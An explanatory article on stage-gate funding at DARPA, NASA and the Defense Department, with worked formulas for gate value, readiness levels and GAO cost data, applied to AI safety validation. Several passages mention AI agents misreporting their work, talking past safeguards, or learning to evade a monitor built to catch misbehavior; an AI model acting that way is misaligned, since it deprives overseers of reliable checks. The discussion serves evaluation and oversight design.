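# Stage-Gate Funding at DARPA, NASA and the Department of Defense as a Template for AI Safety Validation

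## What a stage gate is and how DARPA, NASA and the Department of Defense use one

In stage-gate funding, the funder divides an uncertain project into stages separated by decision points, or gates. At each gate, the project team has to show evidence that the funder asked for in advance, and an official decides whether the team gets money, or the authority to spend it, for the next stage. Governments use the method mostly for expensive things that nobody has built before. Its best-known users in the United States are NASA, the Department of Defense and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency inside the Department of Defense with its own gate process.

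A gate has four parts: evidence, criteria, a person who decides, and the decisions open to that person. The evidence is what the team must submit, such as test results, a design, a cost estimate or a plan for the next stage. The gate criteria are the results or documents a project must present to pass. Some criteria are numerical. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that ARPA-E, the Department of Energy agency modeled on DARPA, opened an electricity storage program in 2010 that funded only teams projecting a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Other criteria require judgment. NASA's reviewers, for instance, assess whether a project's approach to managing risk is adequate.

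One official, called the decision authority, decides whether a project passes the gate, though boards and staff may advise. That official can approve the project, approve it on conditions such as fixing a particular part or bringing in a second supplier, hold it until the team returns with better evidence, or stop it.

The program that produced the first stealth aircraft had all of these parts, though less neatly than in the list. In 1974 Pentagon planners wanted an attack aircraft that Soviet air defenses could hardly detect. As Cheney and Van Atta recount in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, DARPA first paid for small preliminary studies at three aircraft makers and then for three formal study contracts. It wanted to cut the aircraft's visibility to radar by an order of magnitude, and most of the firms' first ideas fell far short. Lockheed, which DARPA had not invited, asked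 to take part without pay. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had believable designs. DARPA's director, George Heilmeier, would not go on to a flying demonstrator without the Air Force's support. The Air Force agreed only after a promise that the money would not come out of its existing programs, especially the F-16. In 1976 Lockheed alone won the contract for the next phase, which was in effect a stop decision for Northrop.

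After successful test flights in 1977, the Pentagon moved the design into a weapons program, skipping the development and prototyping stage that normally comes next. Cheney and Van Atta warn that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures, so this case may not be typical.

### Where the method came from

NASA and the Pentagon used stage gates before the practice had that name. In the 1960s NASA began dividing its projects into formal phases, which it called "phased project planning." The Pentagon introduced a similar contract-definition phase, in which firms worked out a design and a price before the government committed to full development. Milestone reviews followed in the early 1970s. Robert Cooper, a management professor, later took the idea to companies under the name Stage-Gate, as a way to drop weak new products before they became expensive.

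Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, left the agency a list of questions that its managers still have to answer before they can start a program. They include what the manager is trying to do, who cares, and how much it will cost. The last question is what "mid-term and final 'exams'" will check for success, and answering it means defining gates. Revision D of NASA's project rules introduced the agency's current terms "key decision point" and "decision authority," as NASA (2013) explained to its staff.

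### The gates at the three agencies

The Department of Defense has by far the most money at stake. It expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion to develop and buy its costliest weapon systems, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Of the 104 programs reviewed, 75 were "major defense acquisition programs." A program normally qualifies when the department expects to spend more than $525 million on its research, development and testing, or more than $3.065 billion on procurement, both in 2020 dollars.

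The Department of Defense instruction *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) sets four main gates for the programs it governs. Milestone A lets a program start maturing its technologies, usually with several competing firms. Milestone B starts full development, meaning detailed design, building and testing. Milestone C allows production in small numbers, and a later decision allows production at the full rate. Either the under secretary for acquisition or a senior acquisition official in the relevant military service makes these decisions for the largest programs.

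The evidence changes from one milestone to the next. At Milestone A it is mainly plans and analysis: an acquisition strategy, a list of the technologies that still need work, a test strategy, and a calculation that the department can afford the system over its whole life. For major programs the department also wants an independent cost estimate and an independent technical risk assessment. At Milestone B the program must show that it has reduced its risks enough to justify a commitment to design and produce the system. Reviewers often rate the maturity of the technology on a nine-step scale, the technology readiness level. At Milestone C the authority reviews results from developmental tests and considers whether the design has stopped changing. Full-rate production can begin only after operational tests, and for major programs the Pentagon's director of operational testing must first report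 whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable.

The department also sets criteria ahead of time. At Milestone A, the decision authority sets what the program must achieve to leave the phase it is about to enter, along with the entrance criteria for full development. At Milestone B, the authority lists the specific technical events that must happen before production can start. These programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO, so a program manager knows the criteria for the next milestone years in advance.

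Some products, such as warships and spacecraft, are too expensive to build solely for testing, so the department may merge Milestones B and C, test the first one built and then put it into service. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) still teaches the sequence from Milestone A to full-rate production in *Major Capability Acquisition*, a page for the people who run these programs. But in November 2025 the department began another overhaul, under its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, to give program leaders more authority to move money.

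NASA's gates carry the name key decision point, or KDP, and run from A to F. Under the rules that NASA (2024) issued for space flight projects, the decision authority uses a KDP to judge whether a project is ready for its next phase and to set the content, cost and schedule of the work ahead. Before the meeting, an independent Standing Review Board examines the project together with its manager. The board applies six criteria:

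- fit with the agency's strategic goals
- the management approach
- the technical approach
- the cost and schedule estimates and the funding strategy
- resources other than money
- the handling of risk

The decision goes into a signed memorandum, which also states how far the project's managers may change their plans without asking again.

KDP C matters most. Before it, NASA works with a target range for cost. At KDP C it sets a baseline, the approved cost and schedule against which others will measure the agency. For projects of $250 million or more, this baseline becomes a commitment to the White House budget office and Congress. GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review of the agency's major projects, covers 36 projects with a combined lifetime cost of at least $70 billion. Eighteen had passed into development, and 17 were still in the design phases and had no baseline yet. The remaining one,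 the program that buys crew flights from private companies, follows its own life cycle and never set a baseline.

Passing a gate does not guarantee funding at NASA or the Department of Defense. The department budgets in a separate process, and Congress appropriates the money. In its 2026 budget request, the White House proposed canceling 19 of the 36 NASA projects, but Congress kept the agency's funding roughly level.

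DARPA works on a smaller scale and with far fewer documents. It pays outside teams to do all its research. According to Azoulay and colleagues, about 100 program managers oversaw some $3 billion a year in 2018. A program manager, who serves three to five years, comes up with a program, gets it approved by an office director and the DARPA director, and can then choose teams without outside peer review. The gates come inside the program as go/no-go criteria, which are measurable targets that a team must meet to be funded for the next phase.

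DARPA has applied such targets more or less strictly depending on who was in charge. Heilmeier emphasized them, and so did Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008. Under Tether, DARPA ended projects that missed a milestone. In the 1960s and 1990s, the agency preferred to fund good people and leave them alone. It is hard to establish how often DARPA stops a team at a gate, because the agency has almost never given scholars access to its internal records. ARPA-E has been more open. Its managers extended budgets and timelines more often than they cut them, but they were far more likely to end a project if it had missed a major milestone.

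| Gate | Who decides | What a "go" opens | Money that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Milestone A | Milestone decision authority: the under secretary for acquisition or a service's acquisition official | Technology maturation | Contracts to reduce technical risk, often with several firms |
| DoD Milestone B | Same | Full development | Development contracts; total research and testing above $525 million puts a program in the top class |
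| DoD Milestone C | Same | Initial production | Contracts for the first production units |
| DoD full-rate production | Same | Production in quantity | The main purchase; total procurement above $3.065 billion puts a program in the top class |
| NASA KDP A and B | Associate Administrator for projects over $2 billion; usually the head of the mission directorate for smaller ones | Concept work, then preliminary design | Funds for the design phases, within a target cost range |
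| NASA KDP C | Same | Final design and fabrication | The development budget, under a fixed baseline |
| NASA KDP D and E | Same | Assembly and testing, then launch and operations | The rest of the baseline budget |
| NASA KDP F | Same | Retirement of the spacecraft | Closeout costs |
| DARPA program approval | Office director and DARPA director | A new program | No standard sum; the program manager proposes a budget |
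| DARPA go/no-go point | Program manager | The team's next phase | No standard sum; a team can receive millions of dollars |

The three agencies differ more than the table suggests. DARPA pays for knowledge by funding rival approaches, many of which it expects to fail. Azoulay and colleagues note that a single success in such a portfolio can justify many failures. When a team misses its target, the agency still learns something and loses only what it spent on that contract.

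NASA usually builds one spacecraft, with no spare. If it stops a telescope halfway through construction, it has spent most of the money and has nothing to launch. NASA therefore does much of its scrutiny before KDP C, while the project is still a design.

The Department of Defense spends the most late in a program, when it orders hundreds or thousands of identical units, and a flaw missed at Milestone C appears in every one. The department therefore asks for its strongest evidence, tests of real production units under realistic conditions, just before it commits to full production.

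### AI evaluation and AI safety validation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. A tester might check whether a model can break into a computer network, how often it misreports its own work, or whether a hostile user can talk it out of its safeguards. A model may do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The Pentagon already tests AI as part of its ordinary development work. It published a guidebook on the developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in February 2025, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

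AI safety validation means gathering evidence that an AI system, or a method meant to make one safe, works as claimed under the conditions in which it will be used. Suppose a company sells a monitor designed to catch an AI agent misbehaving. An evaluation could measure what share of deliberately planted bad actions the monitor flags. To validate the monitor, the buyer would also need some reason to think that real misbehavior resembles the planted kind, that the agent cannot learn to evade the monitor, and that the monitor still works when it watches thousands of agents at once.

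A government might want to fund or buy AI in stages because it knows very little at the start about what it is paying for, and the developer usually knows more. An agency that funds safety research could give a dozen teams modest sums to try out their methods, then give much more money to the few whose results hold up. An agency that buys AI could run a system in one office before giving it to the whole department, and specify in the contract what the system must demonstrate before the wider rollout. Scheduled decisions also give officials regular chances to say no, which is harder in the middle of a contract. AI products also change quickly, so a department that tests a model only at purchase may find within a year that the supplier has replaced it with one that nobody in government has examined.

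## What a gate is worth: the arithmetic of funding in stages

Economists treat a project funded in stages as an option, because paying for one stage gives the funder the right, but not the obligation, to pay for the next. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) works out when such a project is worth funding. In its model, the costs come stage by stage, the benefit arrives only at the end, and each stage reveals more about how large the benefit will be. The funder can stop at any point. The calculation leaves out money already spent because stopping does not recover it, though officials often find it hard to ignore.

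The right to stop can make a project worth starting even when the project as a whole looks likely to lose money. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of an oil field that will probably be unprofitable. A seismic test may still be worth buying, because it costs little compared with a drilling rig and the company will drill only if the result is encouraging. More uncertainty about the field strengthens the case for testing, because the company loses only the price of the test if the result is bad and could gain a whole oil field if it is good.

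In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied the model to whether the US government should subsidize liquid fuel made from coal, a question under debate in 1980. They assumed that $10 billion would pay for three to five full-size plants and resolve most of the uncertainty about the fuel's cost. Under their assumptions, the government should start the program if it expected coal fuel to cost at most $11 a barrel more than oil. If it had to commit to the whole program at once, it should do so only if it expected coal fuel to cost at least about $2.50 a barrel less than oil.

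### One gate, with numbers

That model assumes continuous review, which few agencies practice. More often an agency has one decision to make and one test to inform it, and simple algebra covers that case. It needs six quantities:

- p, the chance that the technology works
- V, the value if it does
- C, the cost of the next stage
- T, the cost of the test
- s, the chance that a sound project (one whose technology works) passes
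- f, the false pass rate, or the chance that an unfit project passes

Without a gate, the agency pays C whatever happens and receives V with probability p. On average the next stage is worth

pV − C

With a gate, a sound project passes with probability p·s and brings in V − C. An unfit one passes with probability (1 − p)·f and wastes C. Every other project stops there and costs nothing more, but the agency pays for the test each time. The stage is now worth

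p·s·(V − C) − (1 − p)·f·C − T

If a project has a 20% chance of being sound (p), a sound project is worth $500 million (V) and an unfit one nothing, and the stage costs $60 million (C), then funding the stage without a gate is worth 0.2 × 500 − 60 = $40 million on average. A strict gate that costs $5 million (T) and passes 90% of sound projects and 10% of unfit ones raises the average to $69.4 million. Sound projects that pass contribute 0.2 × 0.9 × (500 − 60) = $79.2 million, from which we subtract 0.8 × 0.1 × 60 = $4.8 million spent on unfit projects that pass and the $5 million cost of the gate.

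Suppose instead that the agency has waived so many criteria that its reviewers pass every sound project and 90% of the unfit ones. The value is 88 − 43.2 − 5 = 39.8, slightly less than with no gate, because the agency is paying for a test that stops only one unfit project in ten.

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the gain from having a gate:

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·C − p·(1 − s)·(V − C) − T

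The first term is the money the agency saves by stopping unfit projects, and the second is the value it loses by killing sound ones. For the strict gate the sum is 43.2 − 8.8 − 5 = 29.4.

A pass should also change what the agency believes about the project. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a project is sound, given that it passed, is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

After the strict gate, this probability is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69. After the lenient one, it is 0.20 / 0.92, or 0.22, barely above the 0.2 the agency started with. The decision authority may see the same "passed" result in both cases.

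The formulas also help explain why DARPA can fund so many projects that it expects to fail. A project with these costs and benefits needs at least a 12% chance of working to break even without a gate, but only 3% with the strict gate. At p = 0.1, for example, the ungated stage loses 10 on average and the gated one gains 29.2. This is the same calculation as in the seismic test, in different units.

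But once p reaches 0.5 in this example, a strict gate rejects so many sound projects that the agency would do better without it. The same happens at p = 0.2 if V rises to about 2,000. An agency looking for breakthroughs should therefore worry more about rejecting good work than about funding some bad work for another year.

### Retests

Many gates let a team that fails come back. If each attempt is a fresh draw, an unfit project passes at least once in n tries with probability

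1 − (1 − f)^n

At f = 0.1, an unsound project has a 10% chance of passing on the first try, 27% within three and 65% within ten, even if nothing about it improves. The formula applies when luck affects the result, for instance through the choice of reviewers or the conditions on the day of the test. It doesn't apply if the team fixes the fault between attempts, since the project may then be sound, or if the project fails for the same reason every time, since trying again won't help.

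Retests also help sound projects, 99.9% of which pass within three tries. In the example, the sound projects that pass on a retest add 8.7 in value and the extra unfit projects that pass subtract 8.2, so most of the drop in value comes from paying for more tests.

| Gate | s | f | Value of the stage | Chance that a project that passed is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40 | 0.20 |
| Strict, one try | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 0.69 |
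| Strict, up to three tries | 0.999 | 0.271 | 63.0 | 0.48 |
| Lenient, one try | 1 | 0.9 | 39.8 | 0.22 |

An agency that risks only its own money can afford to be fairly generous with second chances.

### When a wrong pass does harm

So far the worst outcome has been a wasted 60. A missile that explodes in the launcher, or an AI system that leaks a hospital's records, costs far more than the stage that paid for it. Call the benefit of approving a safe system B and the loss from approving an unsafe one L. If p is now the chance that the system is safe, approval pays on average only when p·B is greater than (1 − p)·L, or

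p / (1 − p) > L / B

The left side is the odds that the system is safe. In the example, where the only loss was waste, B was 440 and L was 60, so the odds had to exceed 0.14. The starting odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, were already higher than that, which is why the project was worth funding even without a gate. If an unsafe system would do 99 times as much damage as a safe one would do good, the odds have to exceed 99, which means the agency must be more than 99% sure the system is safe.

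Each pass multiplies the odds by s / f. For the strict test that is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the odds go from 0.25 to 2.25 after one pass, 20.25 after two and 182.25 after three. The agency needs three independent strict tests, or 57 lenient ones, since each lenient pass multiplies the odds by only 1.11.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives an equivalent threshold for releasing AI models, using red-team campaigns in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a campaign would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If the campaign would instead succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, finding nothing is much weaker evidence, and five such results together are weaker than one from the first campaign.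 A developer can estimate how often a campaign succeeds against dangerous models by running it on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories often build such models, Kaur notes, but almost never report this rate. For very rare failures, a plain set of test questions would have to be impractically large.

Counting harm also changes the value of retests. If L is 99 times 440, letting unfit systems try three times instead of once costs about 6,000 more on average, compared with 8.2 more when waste was the only risk. Requiring three passes in a row lets only one unfit system in a thousand through, and the gate gains 22 after the cost of the tests, whereas approving after two passes would lose about 280. However, 27% of sound systems fail at least one of the three tests.

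### Tests that share a blind spot

Multiplying the odds assumes that the tests are independent, so that an unfit system that passes the first is no more likely than any other unfit system to pass the second. If all three tests use the same questions, or rest on the same wrong assumption about how people will use the system, the second and third will also miss a flaw that the first cannot detect. In the extreme case, the second and third passes add no evidence, and the odds stay at 2.25.

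Partial overlap also sharply limits how far passes can raise the odds. Say 5% of unfit systems have a flaw that none of the tests can detect. Those systems pass however often the agency runs the tests, so no number of passes can raise the odds by more than a factor of 1 / 0.05, or 20. Odds that start at 0.25 can never exceed 5. To reach odds of 99, the agency must shrink this blind spot to fewer than one unfit system in 396, which it can't do by repeating the same kind of test.

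Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safeguards. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail in one case in 10 billion if their failures are independent, and in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated. They compare seven ways of making AI systems safe and tentatively conclude that many could fail under the same conditions.

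People can easily overestimate how independent two efforts are. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had programmers at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran a million tests on them. Each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

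The same thing happens when AI models grade the work of other AI models, as they now often do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. That makes them worth about 1.4. The formula describes how precise the panel's average is, so putting 1.4 into the odds calculation is only a rough guide. As a rough guide, though, three passes would then raise the odds from 0.25 to between 5 and 6, instead of 182.

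Choosing testers from different companies may not help much. On one set of questions, Hossain and colleagues found about the same error correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Google models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, had reported more overlap in errors between models from the same developer. Both studies found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Mixing strong and weak models worked better. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often (91.5%) than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

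Kaur counts a second test as independent only if it uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first. By that rule, an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one test. The rule guards against lucky results but does less about blind spots, because a new operator who follows the same method can miss the same flaw.

### Guesses, delay and good projects lost

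The weakest numbers in these formulas are usually p and V. The synfuels calculation depended on the price of oil ten years ahead. In 1980 Weitzman and colleagues put coal fuel at $44 a barrel and oil at $30, a gap of $14. Their rule allowed a gap of at most $11, so the government should not start if the gap lasted. It should start if oil prices rose by more than 1.5% a year after inflation and only the coal-related part of the fuel's cost rose with them. They thought this plausible and recommended going ahead, but oil prices collapsed a few years later.

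For NASA, V is not naturally measured in dollars, because missions produce scientific results. Shishko, Ebbeler and Fox (2004) recognized this in *NASA technology assessment using real options valuation* when they tried to rank technologies for funding. Belz, Eckhause and colleagues (2021), in *A Real Options Approach to Project Selection*, avoided the problem by scoring projects on technical progress. They studied NASA's awards to small businesses, which from 2011 offered up to $125,000 for a six-month first phase and up to $750,000 for a two-year second phase. They took their probabilities from the program's record of how far projects had advanced. That is a much better source for p than a manager's hunch, but it requires many similar past projects. The program also had to spend its whole budget every year, so stopping one project only moved the money to another. In that situation, C should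 stand for what the next-best project would have delivered.

For AI systems, the loss from a wrong pass may be the hardest number to pin down. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks under different release conditions. It finds that, as of June 2026, keeping the most advanced models inside the company was the only option clearly below its limit for acceptable harm. Its inputs are assumed, and the next step it proposes is to replace them with estimates based on historical data. The ratio of 99 above is also just an illustration.

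An agency does not always need precise inputs. The strict gate in the example beats having no gate at any p below 0.5, so a manager who is unsure whether p is 0.1 or 0.3 can still be confident the gate is worth having. The answer is more sensitive to p when a wrong pass does harm. At p = 0.05, the agency would need four independent passes instead of three.

Testing also takes time, and the technology may be worth less when it arrives. If the delay reduces V, the gate's value falls by p·s times the reduction. In the example, the gate stops being worthwhile only if the delay removes about a third of V, which could happen in a field where products go out of date within a year. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four stopping points are nearly as good as continuous review. In their calculations, a program with a single stopping point could justify less than half the cost premium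 that continuous review could. A second and third gate may therefore add a good deal of value, but a tenth would mostly add delay.

Gates also kill sound projects, and these mistakes are hard to see afterwards because nobody finishes the project. The Army's Javelin anti-tank missile was nearly one of them. In 1986 the Army paid three teams $30 million each to build and fly competing guidance systems, one using a laser beam, one an optical fiber and one an infrared seeker. In *Real Options in Military System Acquisition*, Angelis, Ford and Dillard (2013) calculated that the right to drop the laser design if it failed was worth $92 million, almost exactly the $90 million the Army paid for all three. That figure is too high because they counted the whole price of the missile as a saving, even though the Army would then have no missile.

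Their ranking of the designs is more useful, although they chose the probabilities for illustration. The infrared design was the most expensive, and they gave it the lowest chance of success, 40%. Once they weighted its effectiveness by that chance, it came last. The laser did best in the Army's own cost-effectiveness study. A gate based only on expected scores would have stopped the infrared missile in 1989, but the selection board picked it because a soldier could fire it and immediately take cover. Development took 54 months instead of the planned 36 and cost $443 million instead of $298 million, but the missile, the Javelin, became a successful weapon.

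## Readiness levels and confidence estimates as evidence

The formulas for a gate start from p, the chance that the technology works, but nobody can look up p for something that has never been built. The Department of Defense and NASA rely on two other kinds of evidence. One is the technology readiness level (TRL), which indicates how demanding a test the technology has already passed. The other is a computer simulation of a whole project, which NASA uses to estimate the chance of staying within a given budget and launching by a given date. A readiness level is only a rank, and the simulation estimates the chance of meeting a budget and schedule, so an official still has to infer p from this evidence.

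### The nine levels

A technology moves up the scale when its developers test a more finished version of it in conditions closer to real use and with more of the surrounding system attached. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide*, published in 2020, puts paper studies at level 1, laboratory demonstrations at around level 4 and successful use in the field at level 9. The table uses the example of an imaginary heat-seeking guidance unit for an anti-tank missile, similar to the infrared seeker that the Army chose for the Javelin.

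| Level | What the developers have done | The heat seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles | Physicists measure the infrared light that warm engines give off |
| 2 | Worked out a possible use | Engineers sketch a missile that steers toward a tank's heat |
| 3 | Shown that the critical function works | On a bench, a detector tells a warm metal plate from a cool background |
| 4 | Tested the components in a laboratory | A hand-wired detector, cooler and computer follow a warm target across a room |
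| 5 | Tested the components in a relevant environment | A sturdier version tracks real tanks on a test range, through dust and rain |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | A prototype of nearly the final size tracks tanks from an aircraft that flies the missile's approach |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment | Soldiers fire prototype missiles at moving tanks in the field |
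| 8 | Finished the system and qualified it by test | The final missile passes its full series of tests, including heat, cold and rough handling |
| 9 | Used the system successfully in real missions | Army units use the missile in combat |

Most disputes about the scale concern levels 6 and 7. A relevant environment reproduces the conditions most likely to make the technology fail, and GAO advises assessors to identify those conditions separately for each technology. For the seeker, they might be dust, vibration and a sun-heated hillside behind the tank. An operational environment is the real setting, with the real users.

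Agencies define the levels differently. The National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, for example, puts a full-scale prototype in a relevant environment at level 7, while the Pentagon's version requires an operational environment for that level. The same technology may therefore be rated 7 by one agency and 6 by another.

### How an assessment works

An agency runs a technology readiness assessment, which GAO divides into five steps, to get ratings that a decision authority can use. The program manager first drafts a plan and usually recruits the team, for which GAO recommends three to five experts from outside the program who sign statements of independence. Before rating anything, the experts agree on the definitions of the levels, how many tests are enough and what to do if they disagree.

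The team then picks the critical technologies, which are the parts that are new or used in a new way and that the system needs to meet its requirements at the planned cost and date. The team rates only these parts, so the final ratings don't show whether it wrongly left one out. Teams often leave out a familiar technology that the program uses in a new way. The Army did this with the Crusader, a mobile howitzer that it began developing in 1994. GAO found in 2002 that the Army had overestimated how mature the critical technologies were, and the Pentagon blamed the incomplete list partly on the Army's long experience with some of the technologies. GAO now wants teams to work from a full breakdown of the system's parts and to write down why they excluded a technology.

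In the third step, the team checks whether the tested item was close enough to what the program will build, whether the test conditions were hard enough, and whether the results are sufficient. It assigns a level to each technology only after these checks. The Navy followed this process in 2019 for a pod that jams enemy radar from its EA-18G aircraft. It had paid two contractors to demonstrate prototypes in a relevant environment. An independent Navy team then reviewed the contractors' part-by-part ratings and asked for supplementary data. The team confirmed that the technology was available, and the Navy proposed a faster acquisition route partly on that basis.

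The fourth step is the report. The program's managers check its facts and add a written response to the ratings, and the report also includes any dissent. In the last step, the decision authority uses the report at the gate. If a technology is not mature enough, the program can switch to a mature alternative, draw up a plan to mature the one it has, or ask the users whether they would accept a lesser requirement.

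Experts told GAO that a readiness rating stays current for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. Further testing can also lower a rating. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department committed to a series of polar-orbiting environmental satellites when only one of the 14 critical technologies was mature, and the contractor's further testing showed that one technology was less mature than the program had thought.

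Even a rough scale of maturity helps officials compare projects. In 2010 the Department of Energy could not tell policymakers the maturity of two key technologies for cutting carbon dioxide emissions, because it had no standard benchmarks for reporting it.

### What the law requires before Milestone B

For years, Congress required a major program's technology to pass a demonstration in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6, before full development could start. The decision authority had to certify, on the basis of an independent review, that the technology had done so. The authority could waive the certification to meet critical national security objectives, but could not delegate that power. If it did waive the certification, the department's budget documents had to state prominently that the program had not met the requirements.

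In December 2024 Congress rewrote the section on Milestone B approval in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The heading changed from a certification "required before" approval to "factors to be considered before" it. The decision authority must now confirm that it considered a list of factors, one of which is that the technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment." It signs a written record and sends it to the congressional defense committees within 15 days of approval. Congress also deleted the waiver and the budget warning.

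On a plain reading, an official who considers the factor and finds that the technology falls short may approve the program anyway and no longer needs a waiver. The official must still ensure that the information about the program is sufficient to justify full development, but what counts as sufficient is now mostly the official's own judgment.

The defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, did not change this wording. It removed a different factor, a review by the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, according to the updated text in PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*. The section applies only to major defense acquisition programs. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's separate rapid pathway between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies.

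### Do programs with mature technology do better?

GAO has argued since 1999 that readiness levels predict cost and schedule growth, at first from case studies. The Army's Comanche helicopter entered development with five critical technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its costs grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. An anti-armor munition with technologies at levels 2 and 3 had cost growth of 88% and schedule growth of 62%. A Hughes satellite with a solar array at level 6 and a Jaguar car with cruise control and voice controls at level 8 had no overruns. However, the first two were ambitious weapons and the others were commercial products, and GAO notes that changes in the Comanche's scope and funding also drove up its cost.

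The larger comparisons come from GAO's yearly reviews of weapon programs. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) assessed 52 programs worth about $850 billion and compared development cost growth in programs that began with all their critical technologies mature with growth in those that did not. GAO made the same comparison a year later.

| Review and standard for "mature" | Share of programs mature at the start | Cost growth, mature | Cost growth, immature |
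|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006, operational environment (level 7) | 10% | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| GAO, 2006, relevant environment (level 6) | 23% | 18.8% | 34.6% |
| GAO, 2007, GAO's standard | 16% | 2.6% | 32.3% |

The gap is large, but the mature group contains only about five programs, 10% of the 52. The averages also give more weight to expensive programs, which widens the gap. For the cost of each unit bought, GAO found weighted average growth of under 1% for mature programs and nearly 27% for immature ones, compared with simple averages of 2.8% and 19.8%. The 2007 result is not independent confirmation, because it covers much the same portfolio a year later.

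The second row applies the Pentagon's standard, because the Pentagon objected that its policy required only a relevant environment. More than twice as many programs met this standard as met GAO's, but their costs grew almost four times as much. If we ignore the weighting, costs for the programs that met only the Pentagon's standard must have grown by about 30%, nearly as much as for the immature ones. There were at most about seven such programs, so the figure is only a hint. If it holds up, the test that Congress wrote into law predicted little, and most of the benefit came from the step between a realistic test and real use.

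In 2018 and 2019 GAO tried a more formal analysis. GAO checked 15 programs, later 17, against eight recommended practices. Programs that followed at least one of three of them had significantly lower growth in cost and schedule. As GAO lists them, the three were:

- showing all critical technologies very close to their final form in a relevant environment before development starts
- completing a preliminary design review before development starts
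- releasing at least 90% of the design drawings by the critical design review, about halfway through development

GAO reasonably called the analysis exploratory, because testing eight practices against two outcomes at the usual 5% threshold produces 0.8 false positives on average. A year later, GAO reported gaps of 30 to 51 percentage points in unit cost or schedule growth between programs that had followed such practices and those that had not.

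All 15 programs in the first analysis had reached production, so the sample excluded programs that the department canceled before then, such as the Army's Future Combat Systems. Halfway through its development schedule, that program had spent $12 billion and still had 42 of its 44 critical technologies below maturity. The department canceled it in 2011. Excluding such programs probably makes immature technology look less risky than it is.

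Other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction. Programs don't start with mature or immature technology at random. A program that improves an existing radar will have mature parts and a predictable budget because the job is easy, and a manager disciplined enough to wait for test results may also be good at controlling costs. Cost growth also leaves out some early spending. If the Army spends four more years perfecting its heat seeker before Milestone B, the first full cost estimate comes after that work, so none of the extra spending counts as growth.

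Immature technology could still cause overruns, because engineers who are redesigning a seeker can't give a firm size or weight to the people designing the missile around it. A low rating is therefore a good warning, though forcing every program to wait for level 7 would probably save less than the 30 points in GAO's table.

### What a readiness level leaves out

A readiness level applies to one technology at a time. A missile's seeker and battery may each work alone, but the battery may overheat the seeker when both sit in the same tube. GAO states that an assessment does not measure a project's overall risk or its ability to meet its cost and schedule. In the 2006 review, development costs for 29 completed programs rose by 28.3%, with 8.5 points of that coming before the critical design review and 19.7 after it, when programs build the system and test it as a whole. Katz, Sarkani and colleagues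 (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, therefore use two measures of maturity for programs in full development: the readiness levels of the critical technologies, and the share of design drawings ready for release.

The levels are also ranks, so arithmetic on them is misleading. A missile with four parts at level 8 and one at level 3 has an average of 7, but it cannot fly without the fifth part. The difficulty of moving up a level also varies. One technology may go from 5 to 6 in a summer, while another stays at 5 for ten years. Some engineers use a second scale for this, such as the "research and development degree of difficulty," which runs from 1 (easy) to 5 (very hard).

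The last problem is that even an independent team normally gets its evidence from documents the program manager provides, and often from tests the contractor ran. GAO warns that contractors may be too optimistic about their technology, especially before the government awards the contract, and that program managers may accept an immature technology because its promised performance won them funding. Such optimism raises the false pass rate in the gate formulas. In narrow fields, the only people who understand the technology may be working on the program. GAO's fallback in that case is a separate review board that checks the team's methods and findings.

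### NASA's joint confidence level

At KDP C, NASA commits to a cost and a launch date, which readiness levels don't estimate. For its large projects, the agency uses a joint cost and schedule confidence level, which is the estimated probability that a project will both stay within a given cost and finish by a given date.

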